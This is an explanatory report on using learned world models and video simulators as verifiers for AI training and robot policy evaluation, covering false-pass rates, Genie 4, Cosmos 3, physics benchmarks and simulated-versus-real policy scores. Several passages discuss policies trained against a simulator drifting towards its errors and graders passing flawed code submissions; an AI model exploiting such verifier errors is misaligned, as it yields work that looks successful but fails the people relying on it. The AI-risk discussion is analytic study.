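# Learned world models and generative simulators as verifiers: fidelity, exploitation and long-run error

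## What is a verifier, and which domains lack one?

In artificial intelligence, a verifier is a procedure that takes a candidate answer or action plan and returns pass, fail or a score. A program that checks chess moves against the rules is a verifier, and so is a set of tests for new code. AI systems have improved fastest on tasks that come with such a check, because a computer can run it millions of times for little money. Most human work has no comparable check; for example, no program can tell a good drug candidate from a bad one in a few seconds.

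A learned simulator is a model trained on data to predict what happens next, such as how a kitchen will look after a robot arm moves or what a website will show after a click. If its predictions are accurate enough, it could serve as a verifier for tasks that don't have one. This matters for AI safety because some researchers expect AI to be dangerous only where results are easy to check, and their argument weakens if developers can train a verifier for almost any task.

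### Proof checkers, test suites and physics engines

Proof checkers are the strictest verifiers in common use. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every finished proof. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives a simple example in *Lean*. To prove that 3 is odd, one supplies a number k for which 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel accepts the proof with k = 1 and rejects it with k = 2. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A language model can therefore write the proof without anyone having to trust the model.

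A verifier is sound if it never passes a wrong candidate. Lean's kernel is sound, barring bugs, but it checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives. If a mathematician mistranslates a theorem into Lean, the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It takes little compute, but it is not sound. For example, a sorting function that crashes on an empty list will still pass if it handles every list in the suite and the suite doesn't include an empty one. A wrong candidate that the verifier accepts is a false pass. Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. Some of those submissions may still be functionally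 correct, since maintainers may care about things that tests don't measure, such as readability.

A physics engine is a simulator whose rules people wrote by hand. Given a robot's planned movements, it computes forces and collisions step by step. Adding a rule such as "pass if the cup ends upright on the shelf" makes it a verifier. It gives false passes because its rules differ from the real world. Sherry Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, points out that robots trained in such simulators often fail outside them because both the rendered images and the physics differ from the real ones. Simulators also take work to build. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, allow that a simulator can stand in for a verifier, but add that "someone has to write that simulator too".

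Verifier coverage is the set of domains and tasks for which a usable verifier exists. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, M and Karmakar (2026) call a verifier usable only if it is sound, takes far fewer resources to run than producing a candidate does, and stays reliable when a system trains against it. They argue that only proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games meet these criteria today.

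Domains lack a practical verifier for different reasons. Often the standard of success is clear but checking is slow. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, mention biological hypotheses that need months of experiments and drug candidates that need years of trials. In machine-learning engineering, Sherry Yang notes, a single action can mean training a model for days. Elsewhere the check itself does damage, as when an agent practises on a live bank account. Law has statutes and courts but no procedure for quickly judging an argument. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes to build one by hand, pairing a language model that drafts legal analyses with a formal verifier that accepts or rejects each step. Some work lacks even a standard of success. Cao and Yang give the example of the concept of entropy, whose worth showed only in the theories and technologies that later used it.

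### Why cheap checking matters

The best-known statement of the link between checking and progress comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a post of July 2025. Wei starts from the fact that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Other tasks run the opposite way: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, and finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Verifier's law then holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

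- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- a computer can check many solutions at once;
- the verdict tracks real quality closely;
- the verdict comes as a graded score, so that solutions can be ranked.

Wei supports the law by noting that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also observes, benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular. Progress on uncheckable tasks mostly goes unmeasured, so benchmark results cannot show how much slower it is. The mechanism behind the law is easier to defend than this evidence.

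In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier marks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the passes. A check that takes a second can mark millions of attempts, while a clinical trial gives a single result. Quick checks also help after training, through search, which means generating many candidates and keeping the best. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured how much search could gain on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of tasks that an AI agent carries out at a computer's command line. They pooled the attempts of every system on the public leaderboard. At least one attempt had succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks, so always picking a successful attempt would have given that score. Their method, in which a language model scores the attempts, reached 86.5%. The hard part was recognising a successful attempt.

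M and Karmakar quantify the effect of imperfect recognition. Suppose each candidate has a true quality and a verifier's score, both following bell curves, with correlation ρ between them. The highest-scoring of N candidates then has an expected true quality ρ times what a sound verifier would deliver, or roughly ρ√(2 ln N). This grows so slowly with N that a weak verifier needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a sound one choosing from N. For ρ = 0.5 and N = 16, that formula gives 65,536, but it overstates the number at small N, and the exact calculation gives just under 3,000. Real verifiers can do better or worse than the model predicts. In one of M and Karmakar's experiments, on short computer programs, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 delivered only 32% of the sound verifier's value at 4,096 candidates. Language models grading code, with a correlation of only 0.12, delivered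 74% at 32 candidates, because they identified the top candidates well even though their scores tracked quality poorly overall.

Wei also says that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. For example, they can write an answer key for a competition problem or a thorough set of tests for code. Training a simulator would be the same kind of preparation on a much larger scale.

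### The sceptical argument and the reply

The argument that AI is dangerous only in checkable domains rests on the premise that language models have no reliable model of how the world responds to their actions. If so, they can become strong agents only where something outside them checks their work. On this view, AI will stay weak at what people most fear, because most projects that could do great harm, such as developing a new weapon or seizing a state, have no such check.

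Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern neural networks, said in April 2026 that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions. In an interview with Annelies Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he exempted coding and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is itself the reasoning. In a debate reported by The Decoder, he argued that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. His opponent, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, replied that models solve Olympiad problems absent from their training data. That is good evidence of reasoning, but it is consistent with LeCun's exemption, since competition mathematics is a domain where answers are easy to check.

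Kambhampati and colleagues give evidence that language models depend on outside checkers when planning. GPT-4 produced a correct plan for about a third of the problems in Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle. When a sound checker reported the errors back for up to 15 rounds, success rose to 82%. Asking the model to criticise its own work did not help, and on graph-colouring problems it made results worse, because the model failed to recognise correct answers it had already found and moved on to wrong ones. These figures are for GPT-4, released in 2023, and are weak evidence of what current models can do unaided. A plan from such a system is still only as trustworthy as the checker that passed it.

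Reed applies the argument to the domains that matter for how dangerous AI could become. GitHub holds an enormous record of people writing code, but no comparable record exists for closing a funding round, negotiating with the Houthis or winning a knife fight. Reed thinks simulation cannot make up for the missing data. Models practising in a data centre would have no ground truth for measuring their improvement, and some of the necessary data, such as how buyers will respond to a new product, does not exist until the buyers respond. He still expects superintelligence to arrive, but through slow deployment in the real economy, and he invites readers to discount his essay for wishful thinking.

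The reply is that people can train the missing verifiers. Sherry Yang accepts much of the sceptics' diagnosis that agents became superhuman in games, mathematics and code because trial and error is easy there, and that the difficulty of running trials is the bottleneck elsewhere. Yang proposes that the agent do most of its practice in a learned model of its environment and act in the real world only occasionally, using the real-world data to correct both the agent and the model. LeCun is on this side too. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build systems that predict the consequences of actions, and if it succeeds, the premise behind his own reassurance will no longer hold.

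### Policies, rollouts and the kinds of learned simulator

A world model, by LeCun's now-standard definition, predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. An agent's policy is the rule or network that chooses its actions. A policy and a world model can run together without the real world. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts what the agent would then observe, and the policy uses that prediction to pick the next action. A run in which each prediction becomes the input to the next step is called a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. A robot that makes ten decisions a second needs a horizon of 300 steps for a half-minute task.

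To evaluate a policy, a world model must predict more than motion. Sherry Yang treats such a model as three learned parts: one predicts the dynamics, one predicts the reward (whether the attempt succeeded), and one supplies realistic starting tasks. The policy's score is the average predicted reward over many rollouts. A false pass can come from the dynamics, if the model shows a cup landing upright that would really have tipped over, or from the reward, if the model counts a tipped cup as a success.

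Learned simulators come in three broad kinds. Interactive video world models generate images in response to actions; Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for instance, generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. Emulators reproduce a numerical solver or a physical record with less computation, as in models that imitate simulations of moving molecules. The third kind is language models. A language model can act as a judge, as in the work of Kwok and colleagues, grading an output or a recorded attempt by predicting the verdict directly, without predicting the intermediate states. It can also simulate the environment, predicting what an agent would see after typing a command or clicking a button, which is the purpose of *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026).

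### Ranking, optimising and certifying

How accurate a learned simulator has to be depends on how its output is used. The least demanding use is ranking, where the simulator decides which candidates to test and the real test still decides what counts as a success. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system that writes imaginary test reports for candidate software patches and sends only the best-scoring patch to the real tests. Ranking requires only a roughly correct order, so a simulator that overrates every candidate by the same amount picks the same winner as an accurate one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives practical advice that fits this use, which is to keep real execution as the check and send cases where the model is uncertain to execution or to a person.

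Optimising against a simulator requires more of it than ranking does, because its score replaces the real one during training. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), a language model reads an agent's solution to a research task and predicts its score, and reinforcement learning uses that prediction in place of the experiment. Training, unlike ranking, changes the candidates by moving the policy towards whatever the simulator rewards, including its mistakes.

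Certifying a candidate with a simulator means accepting its pass without running a real test afterward. People need this most where a failed real test would itself cause harm. A low average error rate is then not enough, because the simulator must almost never pass a wrong candidate of any kind it might meet, including kinds absent from its training data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes to achieve this by building formal verification into the learning process and continually measuring how reliable the model's predictions are. Weaker forms of certification are already in use. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, some web agents simulate each action first and take it only if the simulation predicts success, which amounts to certification when the action is irreversible.

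### Why rare successes make false passes costly

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are good, and a learned simulator passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It passes 9 good candidates and 99 bad ones, so about 92% of the candidates it passes are bad. If it passed only 0.1% of the bad ones, about one would get through alongside the 9 good ones, and about 10% of the passed candidates would be bad.

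| Good candidates | False-pass rate | Good ones passed | Bad ones passed | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | 10% | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

The last row shows why no fixed error rate is good enough in general. Good candidates are rare on hard problems, and if they become a hundred times rarer, the false-pass rate has to fall about a hundredfold for a pass to be equally trustworthy.

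Yet the simulator in the first row is useful for ranking. It cuts the number of real tests from 1,000 to 108 and loses only one good candidate. If each test takes a week in a laboratory, that saves 892 weeks of laboratory time. The same simulator is too unreliable to certify designs, and even the one in the second row would approve one bad design for every nine good ones.

Checking each candidate several times helps less when the verifier repeats its errors, as learned verifiers tend to do. Two checks that each pass 10% of bad candidates would together pass only 1% if their errors were independent. Kwok and colleagues had a language model compare successful attempts with failed ones, and it gave the successful attempt the higher score 74.7% of the time. Averaging 16 repeated evaluations raised that to 77.4%, whereas a majority vote among 16 independent checks of the same quality would have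 been right about 98% of the time.

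## What can interactive video world models simulate today?

An interactive video world model starts from a picture or description of a scene, takes in actions one after another, and generates video of what happens next. Cameras can film almost anything, so these models could in principle simulate kitchens, roads and laboratories without anyone writing rules for them. The best public models now produce about a minute of realistic footage that responds to a user as it plays. There is much less evidence that this footage shows what would really have happened.

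In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) write the prediction as a probability distribution, p(v | o, a, l), where o is the current camera image, a is the planned sequence of actions, l is an instruction in words and v is the video that follows. An ordinary text-to-video generator doesn't take actions as input. Hou and colleagues stress that a believable video is of little use to a robot if it doesn't fit the actions. If the video shows the gripper closing on the handle whatever actions were planned, it can't be used to tell good actions from bad ones.

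### How the model produces the next frames

Raw video is too bulky to predict directly, so an encoder network first compresses it into latents, smaller arrays of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild the picture. The encoder of Wan, an open video model from Alibaba, shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and keeps 16 numbers for each remaining position. This reduces four colour frames at 640 by 352 pixels from about 2.7 million numbers to about 56,000, a factor of 48. The model predicts latents, so a detail that the encoder drops, such as a hairline crack in a part, cannot affect what happens later in the simulation.

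The model next takes in the action, which for a robot is usually a list of joint positions or motor commands. In their survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that one summary of the whole action sequence is too coarse, because each frame has to respond to its own command. Some systems therefore feed in the actions frame by frame, and others draw the robot's planned joint positions into the camera view.

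Most current models then generate the new latents by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a large network takes in the noisy latents, the latents of recent frames and the current action, and outputs slightly cleaner latents. The decoder turns the finished latents into pixels, and the new frames join the history used for the next prediction.

Because the starting noise is random, the same action can lead to different videos. This suits an uncertain world if the outcomes occur in the right proportions. If a cup tips over in three of ten rollouts, someone using the simulator as a verifier needs to know whether a real cup would tip about 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues describe two benchmarks, PAWBench and CaliBench, that sample many futures from one starting point and compare the mix of outcomes with reference probabilities or sets of valid outcomes.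 So far, these tests have covered endpoints in a limited range of scenes, and nobody has extended them to long sequences of actions.

The model can take in only a limited number of past frames, since each one adds computation. An object that stays out of view for long enough drops out of this history, and the model may then generate something else in its place. To address this, WorldMem stores old frames with their camera positions and retrieves them when the camera returns. FramePack keeps the whole history but compresses older frames more. Other systems compress the past into a summary of fixed size, which loses detail.

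Most of these methods preserve what the camera last showed, which is wrong if the world has changed since. Wu and colleagues give the example of an ice cube that should partly melt while out of view but reappears at its old size because the method reuses a stored frame. Similarly, if a robot puts a pan on the stove and turns to the sink, a verifier that later showed the pan unchanged would pass a policy that lets the food burn. A few systems do model changes outside the camera's view. LiveWorld, for example, keeps generating the progress of moving things after they leave the view and projects them back into the scene.

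The last obstacle is speed. Many video generators produce all the frames of a clip together, so early frames depend on later ones. An interactive model can't do this because later actions haven't happened yet. Developers therefore retrain the generator to produce frames in order, a few at a time. They then distil it by training a student model to do in a few denoising steps what the original does in dozens. Going from 50 steps to 4 removes 92% of the network evaluations.

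A world model can generate video at a high frame rate and still respond slowly to actions. With an encoder like Wan's, each latent step covers four frames, so video at 30 frames a second has only 7.5 latent steps a second. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would have to make some of them without a new observation. Wu and colleagues credit the developers of Waypoint-1.5, a model for keyboard-and-mouse play, with reporting the display rate, the latent rate and the control rate separately.

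### From Genie to Genie 4

Google DeepMind's first Genie model, from 2024, learned to generate playable platform games from videos with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. One network compared neighbouring frames and summarised the change between them as one of a very small set of codes. Another was trained to produce the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. Because the code could hold so little information, it came to represent the main change between frames, which in a platform game is usually the player's move. The code can also capture the wrong change. Wu and colleagues describe a clip in which a gripper pushes a block while the camera pans, and the code may record the pan instead of the push. Adding a little footage with known actions helps substantially.

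Genie 2 (Google DeepMind, December 2024) generated three-dimensional scenes from a single image, and a person or an AI agent could move through them with a keyboard and mouse. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and ran in real time from a text prompt. According to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, it uses no game engine, so when a user bumps into a ball and it rolls away, the model has generated the rolling. In January 2026 Google opened Genie 3 to US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026).

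Google DeepMind released Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents it as a real-time simulator with sound, advanced physics and natural human motion. Users can change the weather or add characters while a scene runs. The company's Gemini language models interpret the prompts and help keep the scene coherent.

Google DeepMind's product page for *Genie 4* lists several remaining limitations. Visual details drift, and objects may not persist, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around the scene. Simulating complex interactions among several independent agents remains a research problem. The model does not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and written text is often legible only when the user's description includes it.

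Sources disagree about how long a session can last. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容*, reports that a single simulation can now last two minutes, up from about one. The product page gives "around a minute of continuous interaction" as a current limit, which is the better guide because it comes from the developer. A minute is long enough to put a cup on a shelf but not to cook a meal.

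Genie 4's limits differ little from Genie 3's. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* lists the earlier model's limits as restricted agent actions, unreliable simulation of several agents, inexact real locations, text that appears only when prompted, and interactions of a few minutes. Fourteen months later, Genie 4 has sound, live editing and more realistic pictures, but its stated session length is, if anything, shorter.

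Google DeepMind also shows an early robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon, a language model, writes a multi-step plan and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders. The captions describe what should happen, and a model trained to follow its prompt will tend to show those steps succeeding, even where a robot's motor commands could fail. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the plan would work. On the same page, the company illustrates plausible cause and effect with a robot arm whose pipette sets off tiny electric sparks as it dispenses liquid. The sparks would be an error in a verifier, although a film-maker may want them.

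Atlas, from the company World Labs, does better on real places. *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that assigns each input image a position in three-dimensional space and then generates the view from any camera position the user specifies. It produces up to a minute of video at 1440p and can also output explicit 3D models. In one example, Atlas starts from a photograph of a garden, reproduces the garden and invents the buildings around it. A second photograph lets it reproduce the cottage next door, and a third lets it reproduce the main house. World Labs finds that two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, and the model accepts more than a hundred.

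This could provide an accurate copy of the room where a robot has to work, for use in checking plans. It does not predict the consequences of the robot's actions, because moving a camera changes nothing in the scene.

### Two designs in NVIDIA's Cosmos 3

NVIDIA builds its world models mainly for robots and self-driving cars. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes Cosmos 3 as a family of open models that handle text, images, video, sound and actions, the smallest with 4 billion parameters. In November 2026 the company released four interactive versions of the 16-billion-parameter model, two for driving and two for robots. According to a Korean-language summary of the technical report, *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026), the original model generates a whole clip at once. NVIDIA then trained it in four further stages to generate short pieces in order, with four denoising steps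 for each.

The two robot models differ in whether they rely on a physics engine (O'Shei, 2026, *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*). With Sim-Transfer, a conventional physics engine computes the contacts, the distance to each surface and the outline of each object, and the network turns these into realistic camera images. Sim-Bimanual, for two-armed robots, has no physics engine. Its network predicts the frames directly from 59 joint values, so it has to model the physics as well as generate the images.

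| Model | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-Bimanual | one GB300 chip | 48.1 frames a second, for video that plays at 30 |
| Sim-Transfer | one GB200 chip | 15.85 frames a second |
| Sim-Auto (driving), one camera | one GB200 chip | meets its real-time target |
| Sim-Auto, seven cameras and lidar | sixteen GB200 chips | 16.7 frames a second |

At these speeds, a half-minute trial in Sim-Bimanual, which is 900 frames, takes about 19 seconds on one chip, so 1,000 trials take a little over five hours. A real robot would need more than eight hours for the same trials, plus time to reset the scene after each one. One chip is therefore not dramatically faster than one robot, but a developer can rent hundreds of chips more easily than hundreds of robots, and a glass dropped in simulation doesn't need replacing. As a check, the simulator is still far slower than a unit test, which can finish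 in milliseconds.

NVIDIA gave up some quality to make Sim-Auto faster. The model does worse than Transfer-Auto, the slower driving model from which NVIDIA derived it, on image quality and lidar accuracy, and worse than a previous-generation baseline on video quality and agreement between cameras. The technical report leaves open whether developers can rely on the models to train and evaluate policies, which needs separate validation.

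O'Shei considers the design with a physics engine far more reliable for validating robot policies, because when a network predicts each frame from the one before, small physical errors build up and an intended grip can turn into visual noise. The argument is sound, but O'Shei offers no measurements to support it. A physics engine keeps an exact record of where everything is, and rendering errors don't corrupt that record. They can still distort the image the policy receives, which may lead it to choose a worse action.

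The engine has errors of its own, however, and a neural renderer corrects only the images, not the physics. Wu and colleagues note that deformable bodies, fluids, fracture and partly visible contact remain hard to simulate and to recover from video. Someone also has to build each scene. Sim-Transfer therefore improves an existing verifier, whereas a model like Sim-Bimanual could verify tasks for which no engine exists, provided its physics can be trusted.

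Some designs fall in between. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Transfer2.5*, an earlier renderer, accepts edges, depth maps and object outlines from either a physics engine or real footage, so real recordings can replace a hand-built scene. PhysCtrl, which Wu and colleagues describe, replaces the engine with a smaller network that has learned motion from simulated animations and takes forces and material properties as inputs. For driving, OmniDreams generates the sensor data inside a simulator whose own software handles traffic and physics.

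### Tests of physical understanding

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, an early test of whether video models learn physical laws, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video diffusion models on simulated scenes of simple moving shapes governed by known laws. They then compared the motion in the generated videos with the correct motion. Predictions were nearly perfect for speeds and sizes within the range of the training data. Outside that range, errors were about ten times larger, and bigger models or more data did not fix this. In one experiment, the training videos contained only slow and fast balls. Given a ball of medium speed, the model tended to generate a slow or fast one, matching the new case to the nearest familiar example.

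More varied training data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. As the researchers raised the number of scene types from 6 to 60, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10%. Current models have trained on far more footage, so their training data covers a much larger share of everyday events. Their weakness on events outside that data matters more for a verifier than for a film tool, though, because people most need to check designs and plans that nobody has tried.

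*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests video models against real footage. The team filmed 66 scenarios, such as colliding solids and pouring liquids, twice each from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the opening and must generate the last five seconds. The score measures how closely the location, timing and amount of motion match the recording, and 100% means the generated video matches it as closely as a second take of the same event does. No model in the original paper reached 30%. Sora, OpenAI's video model, produced the videos that were hardest to tell from real ones but had one of the worst physics scores.

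Those scores are now out of date. In 2025 Sand AI reported about 56% for its model MAGI-1 when the model continued a video clip, and NVIDIA reports that Cosmos 3 leads the benchmark. That ranking does not show how far the best model remains from a real second take. Physics-IQ also does not test how models respond to actions, so a model can correctly continue a film of a rolling ball and still respond wrongly when a robot pushes the ball harder.

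*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026), one of the newest benchmarks, argues that earlier measurement-based tests covered mainly mechanics and sometimes needed real recordings or simulator data. Each of its tasks fixes the conditions of a scene and specifies a physical relationship that a viewer could measure in the video itself. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, only screens the videos for consistency and for whether the relevant quantity is visible, and the physics score comes from measurement. Eight video models generated 1,280 videos for 40 tasks in nine categories, or four videos per model per task. Each model's 160 videos give a usable average, but four attempts are too few to show how often a model fails at any one task.

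The most informative tests for a verifier change one thing at a time. Wu and colleagues recommend holding the starting state fixed, altering one action or physical quantity, and checking that the affected part of the scene changes correctly while everything else stays the same. PhysEditWorld provides data for such tests by replaying the same game episodes under different gravity settings. What-If World uses pairs of prompts that differ in one physical detail, and scores both how the outcomes differ and how well the surroundings are preserved. MiraBench includes robot actions that should fail, because a simulator that shows them succeeding will mislead anyone who uses it to train or evaluate a policy.

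Visual quality is a poor substitute for any of these tests. WorldArena ranks models both on how good their videos look and on how useful the models are for planning and for evaluating policies, and finds that the two rankings can differ. EWMBench evaluates scene stability and motion correctness separately, and finds that a video can look stable and still get the task's motion wrong.

### Turning a video into a verdict

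A world model that outputs only video needs a separate judge to decide from the frames whether a task succeeded, such as whether a cup ended upright on a shelf, even if the model's physics is accurate. In WorldGym, one of the systems Wu and colleagues describe, a robot policy runs inside an action-conditioned video model and a vision-language model scores the rollouts. In World-VLA-Loop, the world model itself predicts success or failure along with the frames.

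Both approaches add a second learned component that can be wrong. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* uses its vision-language model only for screening because such models still have a limited understanding of physical relationships. Wu and colleagues warn that a learned judge can inherit the blind spots of the model it came from, and they recommend validating judges against human ratings. If the judge and the world model learned from similar internet video, the judge may fail to flag impossible events that the world model generates.

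The design with a physics engine avoids much of this difficulty. The engine stores the cup's position and angle, so a one-line rule can decide whether it is upright, and the network's images matter only as input for the policy. A video-only model has no stored position to look up. Some outcomes also don't show in video, such as whether a bolt is tight enough or a solution has the right concentration, so a judge with only the frames would have to guess.

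## Do policy scores from a video world model match real robots?

Robot developers need to know which version of a policy works best and how often it fails, but testing on hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions one evaluation of 2,500 attempts that took 100 hours of human work. A video world model could simulate such attempts without a robot, and researchers can check its scores by running the same policies on real robots.

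So far, the better video world models usually rank policies in the right order, at least on tasks that resemble their training data. They are much less reliable at predicting how often a policy succeeds, why it fails, and whether a particular attempt would have worked.

### How researchers compare simulated and real scores

Each rollout starts from a written instruction and a real camera image, such as a photo of a table with a banana and a bowl. The policy acts on the frames the world model generates until a time limit, and then a person or a vision-language model marks the video as a success or a failure. The simulated success rate is the share of rollouts marked as successes across many starting images.

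To check this rate, researchers run the same policy from the same starting conditions on a real robot, which gives a paired trial. In some studies, they instead record the policy's movements on the real robot and feed them to the world model, which generates the video that should follow. This is an easier test because the policy never sees the generated frames. In a closed loop, where it does, a small visual error can make the policy choose a different movement, and the simulated and real attempts then diverge.

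Two measures summarise the comparison. The Pearson correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots simulated success against real success. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For n policies with real success rates R₁ to Rₙ,

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · [the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order],

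where the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Each policy contributes the largest real gap between it and any policy that the simulator places on the wrong side of it. Zero means a perfect ranking.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 30% |
| C | 55% | 35% |

In this made-up example, the simulator ranks B and C in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by only 5 points, so each contributes 0.05 to the MMRV, A contributes nothing, and the average is 0.03. The correlation is 0.91. If the simulator had given A 35% and C 50%, so that the worst policy looked best, the MMRV would be 0.18 and the correlation −0.45. Neither measure reflects that the simulated rates are 27 points too low on average.

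### Forerunners and the Veo study

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, described the system they later named WorldGym. They trained a single video model on recordings from many kinds of robot, arguing that many tasks and policies share one set of physical laws. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, judged the rollouts. The system ranked policies in the same order as a hand-built simulator, but its scores were too low for actions from the policy that had supplied its training data and too high for unfamiliar actions.

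*WorldEval* (2025) gives the video model an embedding, a list of numbers taken from the policy's own network, instead of the robot's motor commands. The same method can then serve robots with different bodies. Both projects tested whether simulated success rates rank policies in the same order as real ones, and Wu and colleagues warn that this agreement depends on which policies the researchers include. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or benefits from a simulation error.

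Such tests vary more than their shared vocabulary suggests. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran WorldGym's suite of 17 tasks, with 10 starting images for each. The judge saw only the first, middle and last frames of each 40-frame rollout. The paper took its real success rates from another team's published figures, so it compared averages rather than paired trials.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues on Google DeepMind's robotics team ran a more demanding test in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They fine-tuned the company's video generator, Veo 2, on robot recordings to generate all four camera views together from planned robot poses. They compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a bar into a lunch bag, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People marked each eight-second video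 as a success or failure. The study used more than 1,600 real trials across all its experiments.

The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and simulated success rose roughly linearly with real success. But the simulated rates were lower than the real ones, probably because errors in the video spoil attempts that would have worked. The team reports trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects, and shows a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

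The team then tested scenes unlike those in the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle to real photographs, then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that an unfamiliar object would lower performance most, a new background less, and the toys least. Real trials nearly matched these predictions, with an MMRV of 0.06 and r = 0.86, but the correlation is only a rough estimate because it covers one policy and a few conditions. The team also compared five policies on each kind of edit. Agreement was good for backgrounds and toys, but harder to assess for unfamiliar objects because every policy did badly on them.

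The videos also gave clues about why the policy failed. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, a more familiar object. A developer could respond by collecting more recordings with unusual objects.

Simulation is especially useful for safety testing because a failed real test can hurt someone. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes containing hazards and kept those where the policy's safety can be judged only by watching it act. Given the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

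This confirms that the simulator can find real hazards, but it doesn't measure how many the simulator misses. Counting those would require real trials of scenes where the simulated robot behaved safely. A developer who used the simulator to certify a policy would need that count, because a missed hazard is a false pass.

### RoboWorld and the RoboArena leaderboard

The highest correlation comes from a pipeline published under two names, WorldArena and RoboWorld. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) uses the first name. The longer version, *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), describes the same training method and reports the same correlations, but gives 4,186 rollouts where the conference abstract gives 4,188. A different group made the WorldArena benchmark, which ranks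 world models on looks and usefulness. Its successor, *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), adds touch and the training of policies inside the models.

Jeon and colleagues trained their world model on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, using Step Forcing, a method that keeps long rollouts stable. They tested it against RoboArena, the largest real-world benchmark with the same robot setup. Starting from the opening images of RoboArena attempts, they ran eight policies in the model for 30 seconds each and had GPT-4o score the videos. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard.

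The whole evaluation simulated about 35 hours of robot time and took 100 hours on one H100, a high-end data-centre chip, so it ran at roughly a third of real speed.

The figure of 0.989 is based on a judge's scores for each rollout, not on success rates. The scores run from 0 to 5, where 5 means that the robot completed the task and 2 means that it approached the right object without touching it. A rollout received 3 if the simulated object dissolved as the gripper touched it, and 4 if the simulation broke down later. This scale is sensible for ranking policies, because a policy that picked up the right object deserves some credit even if the simulator then made the object vanish. But a developer can't convert an average score of 3.1 into a probability that the robot will succeed.

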